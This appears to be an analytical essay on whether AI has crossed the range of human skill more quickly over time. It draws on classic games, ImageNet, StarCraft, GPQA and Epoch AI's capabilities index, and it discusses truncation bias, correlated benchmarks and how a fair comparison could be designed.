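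Programmers had solved another six of the 15 games by 2002: the four that Allis listed as solved, plus renju and awari. Nobody seems to have recorded when programs for these games first played like beginners. If at least five of the six took less than 25 years to cross the human range, the median for all 15 games would be under 25 years, below the 38 years estimated from the five AI Impacts cases. Adding back dominoes, cribbage and gin rummy could raise the median if AI has not finished crossing the human range in those games.

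## Have crossings become shorter over the decades?

In AI Impacts' collection, AI mostly took less time to cross the human range in domains it entered later. Draughts programs entered the range in about 1956 and took 38 years to leave it, and chess programs entered a year later and took 49. Go programs entered before 1987 and took over 30 years, according to Grace. StarCraft programs entered in 1998 and took 20 years, and image classifiers entered on ImageNet in 2012 and took three.

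On a straight line through these five cases, with Go counted as 30 years from 1987, crossing time falls by about eight months for each year later that AI entered the human range. The line reaches zero in 2024, so it can't be used to predict future crossing times. The pattern is much less tidy when the other classic games are added. The table is ordered by earliest plausible entry date.

| Domain | Entry | Exit | Crossing time (years) |
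|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951–1959 | 1994–1996 | 35–45 |
| Chess | 1956–1967 | 1997–2006 | 30–50 |
| Bridge | Early 1960s–1997 | Not yet shown | At least 29 so far |
| Go | 1968–1987 | 2016–2017 | 29–49 |
| Othello | 1974–1980 | 1981–1997 | 1–23 |
| Backgammon | 1974–1979 | 1994–1998 | 15–24 |
| Shogi | 1974–about 1990 | 2013–2017 | 23–43 |
| Scrabble | 1977–1986 | 1986–1998 | At most 21 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 |
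| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Programs may have entered the human skill range in Go, Othello, backgammon, shogi and Scrabble within a few years of each other, yet crossing it took at least 23 years in shogi and Go and probably 15 or less in Othello and Scrabble. The crossings in Othello, backgammon and Scrabble were about as quick as the one in StarCraft, or quicker, although they began at least 12 years earlier. So a late start isn't needed to explain a short crossing. If ImageNet is excluded, the only evidence that crossings have become shorter is the long crossings in draughts and chess.

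### How quickly does AI now catch up with experts?

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent comparisons between AI and human experts. They concluded that, where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or beating them in one to two years.

Their clearest case is GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. When it came out in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised, and the best model scored 39%. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.7%.

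This climb covers only the upper part of the human range. Educated people from other fields scored about 22% on one subset of GPQA, so the best model had probably already passed them when the test appeared. The scores don't show when AI matched such people, so nobody can calculate a full crossing time from them.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, is a weaker example. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard in 2024, with 28 points out of 42, and its Gemini Deep Think reached gold a year later with 35. Silver medallists are among the strongest young mathematicians in the world, so AI did not start from well below expert level. The conditions also changed, since in 2024 experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the programs ran for days, while the 2025 system read the problems in ordinary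 language and finished within the human time limit.

Older cases allow a rough comparison over the same part of the range, and it suggests that progress there really has become faster:

- Chess programs took 20 years, from 1968 to 1988, to go from an average tournament player's rating to roughly grandmaster strength.
- *A closer look at chess scalings* follows programs on home computers, which started later. The top one had a rating of 1631 in 1984, and by 2005 Shredder 9 had surpassed the best humans, 21 years later.
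- In diabetic retinopathy, the earliest known system was already just below specialist level. Johnson put the time from there to specialist level at around ten years, though her dates for the two, 1996 and 2016, are 20 years apart.

The two chess crossings took about 20 years and the one in diabetic retinopathy took 10 to 20, compared with one or two years for the cases that Margondai and colleagues describe. The difference is large, even allowing for different tests and kinds of expert.

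But their review could hardly have found long intervals, because it dates from July 2026, when a test published in late 2023 could show a crossing of at most two years and eight months. The one-to-two-year figure also applies only where AI has caught up, and the review describes tasks where it hasn't. Robots complete only 12% of real household tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, graders in 2025 still preferred the human expert's work to the best model's in slightly more than half of the comparisons. These tasks have no exit date, so they can't lengthen the typical interval.

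### What does Epoch AI's speed-up measure?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures the pace of improvement and doesn't time any crossing. Epoch AI took the best score on its capabilities index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, which gave 17 record-setting models. It then fitted two connected straight lines. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when the pace rises from 8.3 index points a year to 15.5.

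Epoch AI repeated the fit on 2,000 resampled versions of the data. Two lines fit better than a single line in 80 to 90% of these versions, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line. The 90% range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so there is fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but its size is uncertain.

The cause is less clear. The 90% range for the date of the bend ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, describes the same puzzle for the length of tasks that models can complete. It dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on it. Epoch AI, however, dates the change in that measure to October 2024.

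The fitting method may explain part of the puzzle. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a steeper rise. A fit made of two connected lines can't include a jump, so it compensates by placing the bend earlier. If the slope is 8 points a year steeper after the bend, a four-point jump in September 2024 could move the bend back by about half a year, to March. Ho and colleagues also warned that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

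Whatever its cause, the speed-up is too small to explain a fall from decades to a few years. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's single scale, AI took 29 months to go from average human to domain expert. At half that pace, it would have taken just under five years, still far less than it took to cross the human range in chess or Go. The speed-up also came nine years after AI finished crossing the human range on ImageNet.

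The index has stopped accelerating. In a later analysis that includes models up to August 2026, Epoch AI found a steady gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The best score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months before GPT-5 and by 12.5 in the ten months after it, about 15 points a year in both periods. At a constant pace, AI takes the same time to cross any two gaps of equal width, so these scores give no reason to think that crossings have kept getting shorter since 2024.

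### How much of the fall comes from the closing date?

If AI entered a domain in 2015, a crossing finished by 2026 can have taken at most 11 years. This right truncation can make crossings appear to get shorter over time even when their actual lengths have not changed.

Suppose crossing times are spread evenly between 0 and 50 years and do not depend on when AI entered the domain. The true average is always 25 years. A compiler who lists only the crossings that have finished by 2026 would get these results:

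| Entry | Longest possible finished crossing (years) | Share finished by 2026 | Average of the finished crossings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 100% | 25 |
| 1987 | 39 | 78% | 19.5 |
| 1998 | 28 | 56% | 14 |
| 2012 | 14 | 28% | 7 |
| 2015 | 11 | 22% | 5.5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 8% | 2 |

The average in the last column falls from 25 years to two, even though AI crosses every domain as slowly as before. The third column shows the unfinished crossings that the compiler did not record, which make up 92% of those begun in 2022.

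AI Impacts published its estimates in 2020, which further limits how long a completed crossing could have lasted. On the same assumptions, crossings that began in 2012 and finished by 2020 would have lasted four years on average, so ImageNet's three years are close to what we'd expect without any trend. StarCraft's 20 years are well above the 11 we'd expect for a start in 1998. These two cases therefore can't show that crossings became shorter.

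Much of the apparent drop in crossing times, from 20 years to three, comes from where the human range begins on each task. AI Impacts estimates that image classifiers took over 14 years from early work in 1998 to reach the level of an untrained person, whereas chess programs seem to have started at beginner level. Counting from the first attempt until AI passed the top of the human range, image classification took at least 17 years and StarCraft 20.

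### Did late starters go faster, or did everyone finish together?

If the fall in crossing times is real, it may reflect starting dates, because researchers who take up a task later begin with better methods and faster computers, so AI crosses the human range more quickly. It may instead reflect the calendar period, with a few advances helping many domains at once, so that AI finished crossing at about the same time in tasks it had entered decades apart.

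These explanations are hard to separate because crossing time is the exit date minus the entry date. Each year of delay in starting would shorten the crossing by one year if every domain had finished in the same year, and would make no difference if starting date and crossing time were unrelated. In the five AI Impacts cases, each year of delay goes with a crossing about 0.67 years shorter, which is closer to the first pattern. But truncation also makes later-starting crossings look shorter, so this figure isn't clear evidence for either explanation.

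The exit dates fall into groups. AI finished crossing the human range in shogi, ImageNet, Go, diabetic retinopathy and StarCraft between 2013 and 2018, although it had entered the range in Go at least 25 years before it did in ImageNet. An earlier group, from around 1994 to 1998, includes draughts, backgammon and probably Othello, judging by the date of its decisive match. Some of this grouping reflects when organisers held matches, especially in Othello and shogi.

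On ImageNet, one new method both started and finished the crossing. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in the contest mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012, AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least 25%. AlexNet brought AI past the median untrained volunteer, and larger convolutional networks passed the trained annotator three years later.

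The date of a crossing can't fully explain its length, because a method may work in one game decades before it works in another. Neural networks trained through self-play brought backgammon programs close to the best players in the early 1990s, but Go programs didn't reach the top human level until 2016 or 2017. Shogi programs completed the crossing in the same years as Go without depending on large neural networks.

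Faster computers do not shorten crossings by themselves either. Suppose a program gains a fixed amount of skill each time computing power doubles. If crossing the range takes $k$ doublings, and computing power doubles every $T$ years, then

$$\text{crossing time} = k\,T$$

The starting date does not appear in this equation. A task entered in 1998 begins with much faster machines than one entered in 1957, but it still needs $k$ doublings, so it takes just as long.

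Chess gives a rough idea of how much of the progress came from hardware. The leading home program of 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor, and Shredder 9 ran on a 1,200 MHz processor in 2005, a 300-fold increase, or about 8.2 doublings. By the Swedish association's estimate of 70 rating points per doubling, clock speed would account for about 580 of the roughly 1,200 points gained. Better software and chips that did more work per clock cycle must account for the rest.

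In this simple model, crossings get shorter only if computing power grows faster, each doubling of it brings more skill, or researchers have not yet used the power already available. Unused power seems to explain part of what happened in StarCraft, where DeepMind's well-funded effort came only at the end of the crossing. In such cases, the starting date matters less than when serious effort began.

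### What changes when one model enters many domains?

Chinook could play only draughts, whereas people can use a general model for many tasks without building a new system for each. When a general model improves, it may pass human levels in science, mathematics and programming within the same few months.

That changes what a list of crossings counts. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks. Suppose AI had crossed the human range on all 40 within two years. The list would contain 40 short crossings, but the same few models would have produced them all. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the crossing times, the $n$ cases are worth only about this many independent ones:

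$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the crossing times of 40 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.2, they would amount to about 4.5 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5 they would amount to about two. Nobody has measured this correlation, so these values only illustrate the problem. A compiler who ignored the correlation would greatly overstate the evidence that crossings have become shorter.

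The climb of general models could also be counted as a single crossing, in which case the recent evidence consists of one unfinished crossing. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, these models passed the average person in December 2022 and had not yet passed the top performers when the lab made its projections.

General models also make entry dates harder to find. For most classic games, somebody had to write a program before AI could play at all, and weak early programs left some record. A general model can attempt a new test on the day it appears, and may already be better than most people, as on GPQA. The crossing then seems short because it began before anyone was measuring.

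Combining specialised and general systems creates another difficulty. The 2024 Olympiad result came from systems built for mathematics, while the 2025 result came from a system that could read the problems in ordinary language. A crossing time for the whole field can include both, since each was the best AI of its year. But the one-year gap doesn't measure how fast either kind of system was improving.

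### What would a fair test need?

A fair comparison of crossings across decades would need the same two human levels in every domain, such as a beginner with a stated amount of practice and the median professional. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that scores for the lower level are often missing. The comparison would also need one test throughout each crossing, with a range wide enough to score both groups of people and both old and new systems. The compiler would also have to fix the list of tasks before knowing which crossings had finished.

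The analysis should also give every task the same amount of time. A compiler could include only tasks on which AI had entered the human range by 2016, and calculate the share on which it crossed the range within ten years. Slower crossings would count as not completed within ten years, even if AI has finished them since. Tasks that depend on the same general model would have to count as a group.

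The existing data can't show whether crossings have become shorter. Programs had entered eight of the games in the table before 1998. Crossing the human range took more than ten years in six of them, and it is unclear whether it did in Othello and Scrabble. AI entered two domains later, and the crossing took more than ten years in StarCraft and less in ImageNet. If Othello and Scrabble also took more than ten years, ImageNet is the only short crossing among the ten domains. A single short crossing would fall in one of the two latest domains one time in five by chance, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

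A reliable answer would need many more tasks. To detect a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of tasks crossed within ten years, a compilation would need about 23 independent tasks from each period, assuming the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The 18 games of the early Computer Olympiads could supply most of an early group, if researchers could date the crossings. A late group of similar size would have to come from tasks other than classic games, and few of those have scores for human beginners. Tasks where AI enters the human range in 2026 can't join a ten-year comparison until 2036.
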